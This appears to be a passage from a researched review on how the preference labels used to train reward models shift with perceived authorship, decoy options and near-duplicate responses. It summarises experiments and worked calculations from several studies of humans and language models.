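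In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Half read that a person was dividing the money, and half read that the person had delegated the decision to a language model. Both groups rated the equal split highest. Ratings were lower for the language model in eight of the 11 cases. The difference was 0.10 for giving nothing, 0.21 for giving £4 and 0.20 for the equal split, which is equivalent to about three people in ten choosing the next answer down. The difference was not statistically significant for gifts of £8 or more.

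This drop was uneven, which matters for side-by-side labels. The rating for the equal split fell by 0.20 while the rating for giving everything away, if anything, rose slightly, so the gap between them narrowed. The gap did not close and the highest-rated option stayed the same, so the preference in this experiment weakened but did not reverse.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. They rated rejecting a low offer about equally appropriate whether a person or a language model had made it. They rated rejecting a generous offer, of 6 or more out of 10, as 0.12 to 0.17 more appropriate when a language model had made it. Ratings did not differ significantly between human and language model responders.

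The result for generous offers makes sense given whose money is being offered. A person who offers 8 out of 10 is being kind with their own money, whereas a language model that does so gives away money belonging to the person it works for. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people hold such a model to a norm of not being too generous. If that is right, participants were judging the model as someone's representative, a role that neither dice nor an independent player has.

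Experiments on actual behaviour don't agree with these norms, or with one another. Niszczota and Antoniou cite Sanfey and colleagues (2003), whose responders reacted worse to low offers from humans than from computers. They also cite Borthakur and colleagues (2025), whose responders rejected low offers more often, and high offers less often, when an AI system made them. In an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues (2025), people demanded more when a language model made the offer. Some of these differences may arise because people don't always do what they think is appropriate, or because some games were played once and others repeatedly. The machines also differed, and a simple computer program from 2003 gave responders less reason to look for a motive than a current language model does.

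### When the engineers come into view

People can also treat a machine's behaviour as the act of its makers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* notes that people do not treat AI as a true moral agent and tend to shift blame to its human designers. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) report an experiment that measured how much judgements change when those designers become visible.

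The 1,002 participants, all adults in the United States, read about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. If nobody diverts it, all four die. Diverting it onto a side rail kills one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
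|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants' answers about the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. Mentioning that engineers had programmed the robot lowered approval by a statistically significant 9 points on the first question and 10 on the second, although every robot has a programmer and the rest of the description was the same. When participants judged the engineers themselves, the share who said the train should be diverted was 13 points lower than for the robot described without mention of engineers.

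Fewer people found diversion permissible for the programmed robot than for the repairman (p = 0.027), but the difference between the engineers and the repairman was borderline. Judgements of what should happen did not differ significantly from those for the repairman in either version. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that mentioning the designers changes how people judge a robot, but weaker evidence that people hold designers to stricter rules than a human at the scene.

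Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept a terrible choice in an emergency but object to writing it into a rule that will cover every future case. Alternatively, people may object to handing the decision to a machine at all. Participants' written comments somewhat support the second explanation. Among those who judged the programmed robot, 12.4 per cent mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6 per cent of those who judged the plain robot. However, this analysis was exploratory, and a language model sorted the comments.

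The experiment does not say whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data. Chen and Xie think people might see explicit rules as more deliberate and judge them more strictly. The effect could be weaker for chatbots because developers train them on data.

The equal ratings for repairman and robot need not contradict Hidalgo's rule, because the two studies used different questions. Chen and Xie asked what an actor may or should do, while Hidalgo and colleagues asked how bad an action was after it had happened. The same paper cites thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues in which people held humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas, yet blamed humans less than robots for failing to act. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise describe how reliance on intentions differs between judgements of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character. Labellers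 may therefore rely on perceived intention to a different degree when asked which response is more harmful than when asked which is worse.

### Whose act a labeller judges

A labeller can interpret a chatbot's response in at least three ways: as the act of a helper, the output of a tool, or the choice of the company that built it. Ordinary labelling instructions do not specify which interpretation to use. The experiments above suggest that the interpretation affects the label, but this is an inference, since none of them collected preference labels for training.

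Labellers might compare two responses from an airline's chatbot to a customer whose flight was cancelled. One is warm but omits the customer's right to a refund, while the other is curt but complete. A labeller who sees the chatbot as a helper may forgive the omission as a slip and reward the warmth. One who sees it as a tool will care mainly that the customer could lose the money. A third, thinking of the airline, may suspect that the omission was deliberate and mark the response down even further.

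A change of this kind can reverse a comparison under the formulas of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose response A does severe harm by accident (H = 1, I = 0), and response B does slight harm but looks fairly deliberate (H = 0.2, I = 0.7). The formula for humans gives wrongness scores of 0.37 for A and 0.49 for B, so A is the better response. The formula for machines gives 0.53 for A and 0.44 for B, so B is better. If half the labellers follow each formula, the labels split evenly and the fitted score gap is zero, although no labeller thought the two responses equally good. The example keeps perceived intention fixed, but a labeller who switched from one reading to the other would probably also see more or less intention in the response.

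How a labeller reads an answer may also depend on the prompt. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people accept AI more readily in tasks presented as calculation or prediction than in healthcare, criminal justice or moral evaluation. The same labeller could plausibly treat an answer about compound interest as a tool's output and an answer about a dying parent as the words of a helper. The hidden context, in Siththaranjan and colleagues' sense, would then change with the prompt.

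The closest evidence on text comes from *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), in which people read justifications for moral and non-moral judgements, some written by humans and some by language models. In one class of moral scenarios, participants agreed more with the machine-written texts. Yet in every class they agreed less with texts they believed a machine had written. The perceived source may have affected their agreement, but the experiment did not control what participants believed about the source, so some may have disliked a text first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. A stronger test would show the same pairs of responses to several groups of labellers and tell each group something different about who or what wrote the responses.

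Language models used as labellers may also respond to perceived intentions. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for advice in bargaining games. It recommended rejecting unfair splits in up to 10 per cent of cases when another person had proposed them, but almost never when the same kind of split was one of two allocations to choose from. The effect was weak compared with human rejection rates, which reach about 40 per cent, and newer models may behave differently. But the advice depended on whether someone had acted unfairly, so a developer who replaces human labellers with a model cannot assume that its labels reflect outcomes alone.

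## Adding a clearly worse option: ethical choices and judgements of text

The bargaining experiments changed what a proposer could have done, or who made the choice. A judgement can also shift when only the set of options changes. The best-studied case is the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes people more likely to choose that better option. Huber, Payne and Puto documented it in 1982 in a study of consumer choice.

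Suppose a hurricane has hit a small town and an official must choose between two rescue plans, A and B. A colleague may add one of two decoys.

| Plan | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25 |
| B | 30% | 33 |
| Decoy near A | 40% | 22 |
| Decoy near B | 25% | 33 |

Option A is more likely to work and option B would save more people, so neither is clearly better. A decoy is an added option that is clearly worse than one of the original options but not clearly worse than the other. The decoy near A has the same chance of success as A but would save three fewer people. It is not clearly worse than B because it is more likely to succeed. Adding it makes A the target, the option that is clearly better than the decoy, and B the competitor. Few people choose the decoy, but the target's share of choices tends to rise. With the decoy near B, the roles swap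 and B's share tends to rise.

### Two rules that the effect breaks

Suppose plans A and B each get 50 per cent of choices when they are the only options, and adding the decoy near A changes the shares to 60 per cent for A, 38 for B and 2 for the decoy. IIA requires the ratio of A's share to B's to stay at one to one, but it rises to about 1.6 to one. The result also breaks a weaker rule, regularity, under which adding an option never raises the share of an existing option.

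Regularity is a weaker condition than IIA because some choices violate IIA but satisfy regularity. Suppose half of a group always prefers A, while the other half prefers B and is indifferent between B and a reworded copy of it. Adding the copy leaves A's share at 50 per cent and cuts B's to 25. The ratio of A to B doubles, which violates IIA, but neither share rises, so regularity holds. Disagreement among labellers with fixed preferences can therefore violate IIA in pooled data.

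Disagreement between people cannot by itself break regularity. If each person ranks the options in an order that does not depend on what else is available, a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. So if A's share rises when an option is added, at least some people must have changed how they judge A against B. A developer could account for disagreement by fitting a separate reward model for each labeller, but that would not fix judgements that change with the options shown.

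### Moving the decoy between two rescue plans

The rescue plans in the table come from *Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024), which tests whether decoys also sway choices that affect other people's welfare. Each question has two versions, both with three options, and only the decoy differs between them. Comparing two options with three would also change the number of options, which can shift the shares by itself. For example, someone who picks at random chooses A half the time from two options but a third of the time from three. Each participant answers both versions, so the researchers can count reversals within individuals instead of inferring them from group averages.

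In a target reversal, a person chooses A when the decoy is near A, and B when the decoy is near B. In a competitor reversal, the person chooses B when the decoy is near A, and A when it is near B. Careless choices should produce equal numbers of both, so the useful measure is the percentage of all reversals that are target reversals. At 50 per cent, the decoy has no systematic effect.

The numbers in the questions come from a study by Wedell (1991), who used them for gambles such as a 40 per cent chance of winning $25. Hao and Lewis repeated the study with 150 psychology students at the University of Michigan. They then gave 51 students questions with the same numbers presented as rescue plans. Each student answered ten pairs of questions, drawn at random and shuffled.

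| Decoy | Wedell's gambles | Repeat of the gambles | Rescue plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than the target on one attribute | 75% | 66% | 84% |
| Worse than the target on both attributes | 74% | 57% | 76% |
| Worse than both A and B (control) | 45% | 45% | 33% |

The control decoy, which should favour neither option, had no reliable effect. The other decoys shifted choices about saving lives at least as strongly as they shifted choices about money, although the experiments used different samples and ran at different times.

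Most pairs of answers were consistent. The article gives conflicting figures for how often target reversals occurred. It reports them in about 20 per cent of pairs for the gambles and 10 to 15 per cent for the rescue plans, but a later comparison gives averages of 15 per cent for the gambles and 20 per cent for the rescue plans. Either way, the rate is roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and some of those reversals are noise.

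The clearest figures on how often people choose each option are Wedell's, which Hao and Lewis adjusted so that 8 per cent of people choose the decoy. When a decoy that is worse on one attribute sits near A, 65 per cent choose A and 25 per cent choose B. When it sits near B, 52 per cent choose A and 38 per cent choose B. These shares violate regularity, even though no question offers only A and B. If the decoy near B were removed and everyone who had chosen it switched to A, A's share would be 60 per cent. Under regularity, adding a decoy near A could not then raise A's share above 60 per cent, yet A's share with that decoy is 65 per cent.

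If a developer records only whether people chose A or B, the score gap between them is 0.96 when all the decoys are near A and 0.31 when they are all near B. With a penalty weight of 0.1, ideal reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of A against B by about 14,000 in the first case and by 23 in the second. An equal mix of decoys gives a gap of about 0.62, but nothing in ordinary labelling ensures that decoys are split evenly between A and B.

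### Dilemmas described in words

Numbers make the rescue plans easy to compare, so some participants may have treated the choice as arithmetic. Hao and Lewis therefore wrote dilemmas in which at least some of the attributes are described in words. In one, the participant is a sheriff who has to release a prisoner, and the prisoners' motives for robbery range from paying off a gambling debt to buying medicine for a sick child. In another, the participant is buying a laptop, and the manufacturers range from one that uses child labour to one that pays well and provides health benefits.

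The second experiment had 475 American participants, who saw the two versions of each dilemma on different days. The third had 456, who saw both versions in one session, mixed in with unrelated questions. The table gives the percentage of reversals that favoured the target when the decoy was worse on one attribute.

| Dilemma and trade-off | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering medicine: speed or pollution | 68% | 89% |
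| Unavoidable car crash: severity or probability of injury | 79% | 62% |
| Releasing a prisoner: motive or risk of reoffending | 63% | 54% |
| Releasing a prisoner: motive or victim's age | 54% | 61% |
| Rescue plan: lives saved or chance of success | 59% | 70% |
| Buying a laptop: price or treatment of workers | 43% | 93% |
| Buying boots: price or treatment of workers | 24% | 82% |

In the second experiment, the laptop and boots dilemmas produced the opposite of the predicted effect. Hao and Lewis suspected that the prices were too similar, so participants considered only how the companies treated their workers. When they widened the price differences for the third experiment, the predicted effect was strong. The effect seems to need a real trade-off. If that also holds for text, a decoy is more likely to change labels when the two leading responses are close than when one is much better.

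The overall effects are weaker than those in the strongest rows. In the second experiment, decoys that were worse on one attribute produced target reversals in 22 per cent of pairs and competitor reversals in 15 per cent. For decoys that were worse on both, each rate was 23 per cent, so there was no net effect across dilemmas. In the third experiment, target reversals were about twice as common as competitor reversals with both kinds of decoy, but occurred in only 9 or 10 per cent of pairs.

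Memory probably explains much of this drop, since people who saw the same dilemma twice in one session could repeat their earlier answer. In both experiments, participants as a group showed a clear attraction effect the first time they saw the dilemmas and none the second time. A developer who tests for decoy effects by showing the same prompt to the same labeller twice could easily miss them.

Before the dilemmas in the third experiment, a random group of participants read an explanation of what it means for one option to beat another outright, and learned that some questions would contain such a pair. Their reversal rates did not differ from those of the other participants. Adding a similar explanation to labelling instructions may not help much, although Hao and Lewis point out that participants could have forgotten the explanation by the time they needed it.

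### When people disagree about which option is worse

The table leaves out two dilemmas in which many participants evidently did not think the decoy was the worst option. More than 40 per cent chose it when deciding which hurricane survivor to rescue, and between 18 and 26 per cent chose it in the third experiment when deciding which employee to fire.

This is a risk with any attribute that people may rank differently. For example, the first of the sheriff's three prisoners robbed a middle-aged person to help a friend's sick pet, the second robbed a child to help his own sick child, and the third robbed a child to help his sick parent. If helping a sick child is a better excuse than helping a sick parent, the third prisoner is a decoy for the second. A participant who thinks the reverse sees the second prisoner as the decoy and the third as the target. If that participant chooses the third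 prisoner, the researchers wrongly record a choice of the decoy.

Hao and Lewis had a separate group of 57 students compare the levels of each attribute in pairs. For the experiments, they kept only the attributes for which more than half of the students ranked the levels in the same order. They later simulated 500 participants whose rankings matched those of randomly drawn students. For each simulated participant, a program identified which option, if any, was actually a decoy, and then generated a choice.

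The simulated reversal rates resembled the real ones across dilemmas, more closely for decoys that were worse on one attribute than for decoys worse on both. But the simulation produced fewer consistent answers and more competitor reversals than the experiment. The attraction effect is also built into the simulation, because whenever a simulated person faces a real decoy, the program draws the choice from Wedell's data. The simulation can therefore help explain why the effect is stronger in some dilemmas than in others, but not why it occurs.

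Labellers disagree in the same way about which qualities make text better. If one response repeats another but adds caveats, a labeller who dislikes caveats will find it clearly worse, so it acts as a decoy, while a labeller who wants caveats will prefer it. When these labellers' choices are pooled, the average could look stable even if adding the response shifted their choices in opposite directions.

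True decoys may also be fairly uncommon in arbitrary sets of options. Hao and Lewis count 560 ways to pick three options from a grid with four levels on each of two attributes. Only 128 of these sets contain a target, a competitor and a decoy. In 316, one option is the best. Real responses are not random points on a grid, but the count gives some reason to doubt that every weak third response acts as a decoy.

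Hiring experts might not solve the problem. Hao and Lewis cite Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) as evidence that participants reverse their choices in dilemmas based on the trolley problem, whatever their expertise in ethics and philosophy. In these dilemmas, saving several people results in another person's death. Hao and Lewis also cite studies showing that people's answers to moral dilemmas can depend on whether they judge the options separately or together.

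### Credibility ratings of medical information

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, used a task closer to judging text than choosing a rescue plan is. They had crowdworkers and nine language models rate the credibility of information about COVID-19, and compared ratings given with and without a decoy, which was a more blatant piece of misinformation.

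The decoy affected both people and models, and it affected the models across more topics and conditions. Larger and newer models were better at telling credible information from misinformation, but they were also more likely to rate a piece of misinformation higher when a more obvious falsehood was present.

This rating task differs from the choice between A and B, and part of the result may be contrast, since a doubtful claim looks more credible next to an absurd one. For training data, the direction of the error matters more than what the effect is called. Suppose a labeller rates a sound answer, a subtly wrong answer and a ridiculous one. If the ridiculous answer makes the subtly wrong one look more credible while the sound answer's rating stays the same, the gap between the sound and subtly wrong answers shrinks, and that is the gap the reward model most needs to learn. Developers sometimes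 include very poor responses to check that labellers are paying attention, and this result suggests showing those responses on a separate screen.

### Language models choosing from a list

The same question arises for language models used as labellers, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) is an early test of it. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to act as recruiters for six occupations. In one example, the first nurse has three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while the second has six years of clinical decision-making and three of patient care. They told the models that the two skills matter equally. The decoy has two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, so it is worse than the first nurse on both skills but better than the second on patient care.

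The researchers compared choices between two candidates with choices among three, which directly tests regularity. Because the models strongly favoured certain positions in the list, the researchers presented the candidates in every order and averaged the results. Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target in all six occupations. The effect on GPT-4 was larger on average but appeared in five occupations. In the sixth, mechanical engineering, it appeared once the decoy held the same degree as the target. Adding a candidate who was worse than both of the others had little effect.

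For GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender, perhaps because this made them easier to compare. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a second, inferior CV under another name.

Both models are now several generations old. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tests a different kind of system, Jev, a commercial service that receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the measurements, and then made almost 300,000 calls to the service. Most of the texts were customer requests to sort by purpose, such as questions to a bank.

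For each text, A is the correct label and B is the strongest wrong one. Adding a third option, C, changes the log-odds of A against B by

$$\Delta L = \ln\frac{P(A \mid \{A,B,C\})}{P(B \mid \{A,B,C\})} - \ln\frac{P(A \mid \{A,B\})}{P(B \mid \{A,B\})}.$$

Under IIA this difference is zero. Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so some of the shift is noise. The researchers therefore ran each option set twice, measured how much the repeats differed, and subtracted that from the squared shift.

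For the customer requests, the remaining typical shift (a root mean square) was between 0.20 and 0.52, depending on the added option, against noise of 0.15 to 0.17. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. Gaps between Bradley-Terry scores use the same units, and a shift of 0.3 turns a 70 per cent preference into about 63 or 76 per cent. Adding one such topic changed the top choice for 5 or 6 per cent of the banking texts, compared with 1 per cent between identical calls. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed it for 15 per cent.

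Adding an option that resembled the wrong label took probability away from that label, moving the log-odds by about 0.10 towards the correct one. This is a similarity effect, in which a new option competes mostly with the option it most resembles. The attraction effect predicts a shift in the opposite direction. The result does not contradict the hiring study, because the added option only resembled the wrong label, whereas a decoy is also clearly inferior to the option it resembles. Rajput and colleagues leave true decoys to future work, but their result shows that a purpose-built decision model can violate IIA without one.

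Longer lists of options increased the typical shift, from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255, when the extra options came from unrelated subjects. Other questions in the same call had almost no influence. A developer using such a service could therefore put many separate comparisons in one request, but including many options in a single comparison is riskier.

Results from two smaller models suggest that the shift comes from reading the options together. Kev-4B scores each option separately, and an added option moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.70 to 1.10 for a general language model that reads the whole list in its prompt. A reward model also scores each response separately, but a language model that labels the reward model's training data by ranking several responses in a single prompt reads them together.

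Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also kept the odds stable, with shifts below 0.02. But picking the option with the strongest yes was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev choose from the list, so showing the options together improved its accuracy even though it distorted its probabilities.

### Pictures, descriptions and time to think

Researchers disagree about how far the attraction effect extends beyond the laboratory. Hao and Lewis cite Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), who found that it often disappears when consumers see pictures, taste drinks or have no numbers to compare. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) describes an effect that once seemed large and replicable but whose scope is now in doubt. Valkanova and Yordanov also cite failed replications by Yang and Lynn (2014) and a reply by Huber and colleagues (2014),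 who argue that the effect returns when researchers keep the main features of the original design.

There is also evidence that the effect does not require numbers. Trueblood and colleagues (2013) found it when people judged the sizes of shapes, and O'Curry and Pitts (1995) found it in choices between political candidates in two elections. According to Valkanova and Yordanov, Slaughter and colleagues (1999) observed it with job candidates shown on video without numerical ratings. Other researchers have reported it in monkeys, frogs and slime moulds.

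Text falls somewhere in between. Hao and Lewis's dilemmas show that verbal attributes can produce the effect, but each attribute was a short phrase that participants could compare directly with the others. A labeller who reads three long answers has to work out how accurate, complete and clear each one is, which may weaken the effect. But when one response is nearly identical to another except for an obvious mistake, the comparison is as easy as comparing 25 people with 22. None of these studies measured the effect on preference labels for ordinary chatbot responses.

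The attraction effect also depends on how much time people have. In *Fast Then Slow*, Crosetto and Gaudeul paid participants to make a quick choice that they could later revise, among options with an objectively measurable value. The effect rose at first and then fell as people changed their answers. This fits Pettibone's (2012) finding, cited by Hao and Lewis, that reversals become rarer under greater time pressure. Very hurried people may not notice that one option beats another. With a little more time, they notice and use that comparison to choose, and with more time, they work out the values themselves. A labeller paid by the task could easily stop at the middle stage.

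### A sensible use of limited information

Hao and Lewis do not regard reversals as proof of irrationality. They favour an account by Howes and colleagues (2016), in which people cannot calculate exactly what each option is worth. People instead combine a rough estimate of each value with rough comparisons, such as noticing that A saves more people than the decoy at the same chance of success. They then choose the option that looks best given both kinds of information.

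A simple case shows why the decoy can be informative. Suppose the values of A, B and the decoy are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the chooser knows only that A beats the decoy. The expected value of A is then 2/3, because it is the larger of two random numbers. The expected value of B is still 1/2, because the chooser doesn't know how it compares with the others, so A is the better bet. If the chooser instead knows only that B beats the decoy, B is the better bet. The choice reverses because the evidence has changed, even though the chooser wants the same thing in both cases.

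In the repeat of Wedell's gambles, students with more target reversals also chose options with a higher expected value. Hao and Lewis take this as support for the account, although the comparison was exploratory and the rescue plans did not show the same relationship. The support is weaker because picking decoys affects both measures. A and B are worth almost the same in every gamble, so picking decoys is the main way to lower expected value, and a pair of answers that includes a decoy cannot count as a reversal. Students who picked fewer decoys therefore had more chances to reverse and higher expected values, even if reversing itself had no benefit.

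The decline that Crosetto and Gaudeul observed is better evidence, because a decoy used as a clue to quality should matter less as people learn the options' values directly. It also suggests a way to interpret a labeller's reversal. If the labeller is using the decoy as a clue, more time or help with checking facts should shrink the effect. A reversal that remains after careful checking would be harder to dismiss as a guess, and closer to a preference that depends on the option set.

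## Training on four responses instead of two, and on near-duplicates

A decoy changes how individual people compare two options. But a reward model can also learn the wrong scores when each labeller's ranking of the responses stays the same after another response is added, as in the cases below. The scores go wrong because training pools the labels of people who disagree. This happens most easily when some responses are near-duplicates, meaning that they say almost the same thing.

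### One opinion split between two responses

Xu and colleagues show that a near-duplicate can lower a response's fitted score relative to a distinct alternative. Their example has three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of the people prefer dogs, and the cat lovers pick "cat" or "feline" at random, so the shares are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Matching these shares requires scoring "dog" ln 2 (about 0.69) above "cat", although just as many people prefer cats. The choices violate IIA because "feline" takes votes only from "cat".

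The same arithmetic can make a majority lose. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers like one type of response, 40 per cent like another, and nobody minds which response of their preferred type they get. Each labeller sees two responses of the majority's type (1 and 2) and one of the minority's (3), and picks the best. The majority's choices divide into 30 and 30 per cent, while the minority's response keeps all 40. Fitting the logit formula to these shares means solving

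$$\frac{e^{r(1)}}{e^{r(1)}+e^{r(2)}+e^{r(3)}} = \frac{e^{r(2)}}{e^{r(1)}+e^{r(2)}+e^{r(3)}} = 0.3, \qquad \frac{e^{r(3)}}{e^{r(1)}+e^{r(2)}+e^{r(3)}} = 0.4.$$

Dividing one equation by another gives r(3) − r(1) = ln(0.4/0.3), so the minority's response leads by about 0.29. Without response 2, the shares would be 60 and 40 per cent, and the majority's response would lead by 0.41. With a penalty weight of 0.1, ideal reinforcement learning on the gap of 0.29 would multiply the odds of the minority's response over the majority's by about 18.

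Whether a project has this problem depends on what its labellers record. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers chose the best of four responses, which makes their data vulnerable. Converting such choices into several pairs, which Xu and colleagues suggest might give more robust results, does not help in this example. If each choice becomes a win for the chosen response over each of the others, response 1 beats response 3 in 30 per cent of the records and loses to it in 40 per cent, which gives the same wrong gap. Full rankings, which Ouyang and colleagues collected, avoid the problem. Sixty per cent of labellers rank both majority-type responses above response 3, so the pairs split 60 to 40, as they should.

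Developers can also fit a ranking without splitting it into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) does this with a model's rankings of three to five images, where the model reads pictures as well as text. It uses the Plackett-Luce formula, which treats a ranking as choosing the best of all the options, then the best of those left, and so on. With the three responses above, this formula puts the majority's type ahead by 0.69. But it errs in the other direction, since two duplicates that 45 per cent of labellers favour would outscore a single rival that 55 per cent favour.

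### How large the majority has to be

In practice, developers usually fill an option set by sampling responses from a language model, so its make-up varies. Let $\zeta$ be the share of sampled responses that are of the majority's type, and $n$ the number of responses in each option set. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the minority's type gets the higher score whenever the majority makes up less than this share of labellers:

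$$F = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}.$$

The denominator is the probability that an option set contains both types. Sets with only one type carry no information about which type is better. $F$ is the average share of responses in the mixed sets that are of the majority's type. If both types had equal scores, the logit formula would predict that labellers choose the majority's type a fraction $F$ of the time. When they choose it less often, training lowers its score.

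For three responses and a sampling share of 80 per cent, the majority needed is (0.8 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512 − 0.008) = 0.60. The table lists the majority needed in other cases.

| Responses per option set | 60% of samples are majority-type | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 56% | 66% | 73% |
| 9 | 60% | 77% | 86% |

When people choose between two responses, the majority needed to keep the type most people like on top doesn't depend on how often the language model writes that type, because a mixed pair always contains one response of each type. With more than two responses, the required majority rises as the model writes that type more often. This could affect a team that trains in rounds. If the first round raises the share of majority-type responses from 80 to 95 per cent, the next round of four-way choices needs a majority of 73 per cent instead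 of 66.

Xu and colleagues also simulated the training with a 60 per cent majority and a sampling share of 80 per cent. The language model consistently produced the majority's type of response when trained on pairs with plenty of data, but the minority's type when trained on larger option sets. By the formula, this case is exactly on the threshold with three responses and clearly below it with four. The same condition applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model.

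The proof assumes that there are only two types of response and that labellers are indifferent between responses of the same type. If labellers instead agreed on which of several similar responses was best, that response would keep most of their choices, and a reward model that could detect its qualities would still score it highly.

### Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?

Xu and colleagues then trained an actual reward model, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They present results for one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and report that other prompts gave similar results. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 added some background. Both training sets had 800 queries. In one set, each query came with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the other, each came with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

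GPT-4 also simulated the labellers. With probability 0.3, the researchers asked it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer, and otherwise as someone who wanted to learn more about the question. In both formats, it chose one of its own answers about 70 per cent of the time.

The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. No fixed score could do much better, because 30 per cent of the simulated labellers wanted the other kind of answer. The reward model trained on sets of four was right less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

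The reason is the same as in the three-response example. Three GPT-4 answers shared 70 per cent of the choices, or 23.3 per cent each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer received 30 per cent. The logit formula turns this into a gap of 0.25 in favour of GPT-3.5, whereas the pairs imply a gap of 0.85 in favour of GPT-4. A model that supplies three of the four answers needs more than 75 per cent of the choices for its answers to score higher than the other model's. Sets with two answers from each model would have avoided this, because each GPT-4 answer would get 35 per cent of the choices and each GPT-3.5 answer 15 per cent, which gives the same gap as the pairs.

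No human chose among these answers, and both language models are old. The experiment shows what standard training does with choices that split in this way, but not how often people's choices split like this. A simulated labeller's preference could also shift with the option set. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested language models' choices between financial portfolios against six standard conditions of rational choice, and the models did worst on IIA. However, GPT-4's steady 70 per cent suggests that this had little effect here.

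### Tests with chatbot answers

The later study *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested vote splitting on a wider range of answers but did not train a reward model. Eight language models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Four other language models judged the answers, picking the best of three each time. In some sets, two answers came from close relatives, such as Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, and the third came from an unrelated model. In the comparison sets, another unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the relatives. If relatives take votes from each other, the original unrelated model should do better against the relative that appears in both sets when the other relative is also present.

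The log-odds shifted only slightly, by an average of 0.10 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.16). For comparison, the shift would be 0.69 if three kinds of answer were equally popular and the relatives were as interchangeable as "cat" and "feline".

Even this small shift may come partly from adding up choices across prompts. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, which can move the totals even if the choices on each prompt satisfy IIA. When the researchers compared odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09), though two of the four judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12. The within-prompt result is the relevant one for a reward model, which scores responses to a given prompt.

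This is weak evidence for vote splitting, but the test excludes one of its main causes, disagreement between judges, because the researchers measured the shift separately for each judge. In Xu and colleagues' example, disagreement between labellers causes the whole effect. Bakshi and colleagues also looked at an existing dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. They found a clear sign of vote splitting for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

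### Near-duplicates in a pool of pairs

Showing labellers only two answers at a time prevents vote splitting within a comparison, but near-duplicates in the pool of answers can still distort the scores. Suppose A and B are different answers to a question, and C is B with slightly clumsier wording. From best to worst, half of the labellers rank them A, B, C, another 45 per cent rank them B, C, A, and the last 5 per cent rank them A, C, B. Each pair is shown equally often. The table shows how often each answer wins.

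| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.50 |

Most labellers prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But B wins the most comparisons overall, so it gets the highest Bradley-Terry score. B's score is about 0.44 higher than A's, which implies that 61 per cent of labellers prefer B to A, but 55 per cent actually prefer A. Without C in the pool, A's score would be 0.20 higher than B's.

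The 95 per cent vote for B over C shows that almost everyone notices C's clumsier wording, but not that they care much about it. Bradley-Terry converts a lopsided vote into a large score gap whether the preference is strong or slight, so B's score benefits from an easy comparison that A didn't have.

Votes between real chatbots show a milder version of this pattern. Bakshi and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena and found that votes between related models were more lopsided than the scores predicted. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted, so a predicted 70 per cent preference would become 76 per cent. Voters also declared ties more often between such versions (44 per cent of votes) than between unrelated models (35 per cent). A correction hardly changed the leaderboard order, partly because about 89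 per cent of the votes were between unrelated models.

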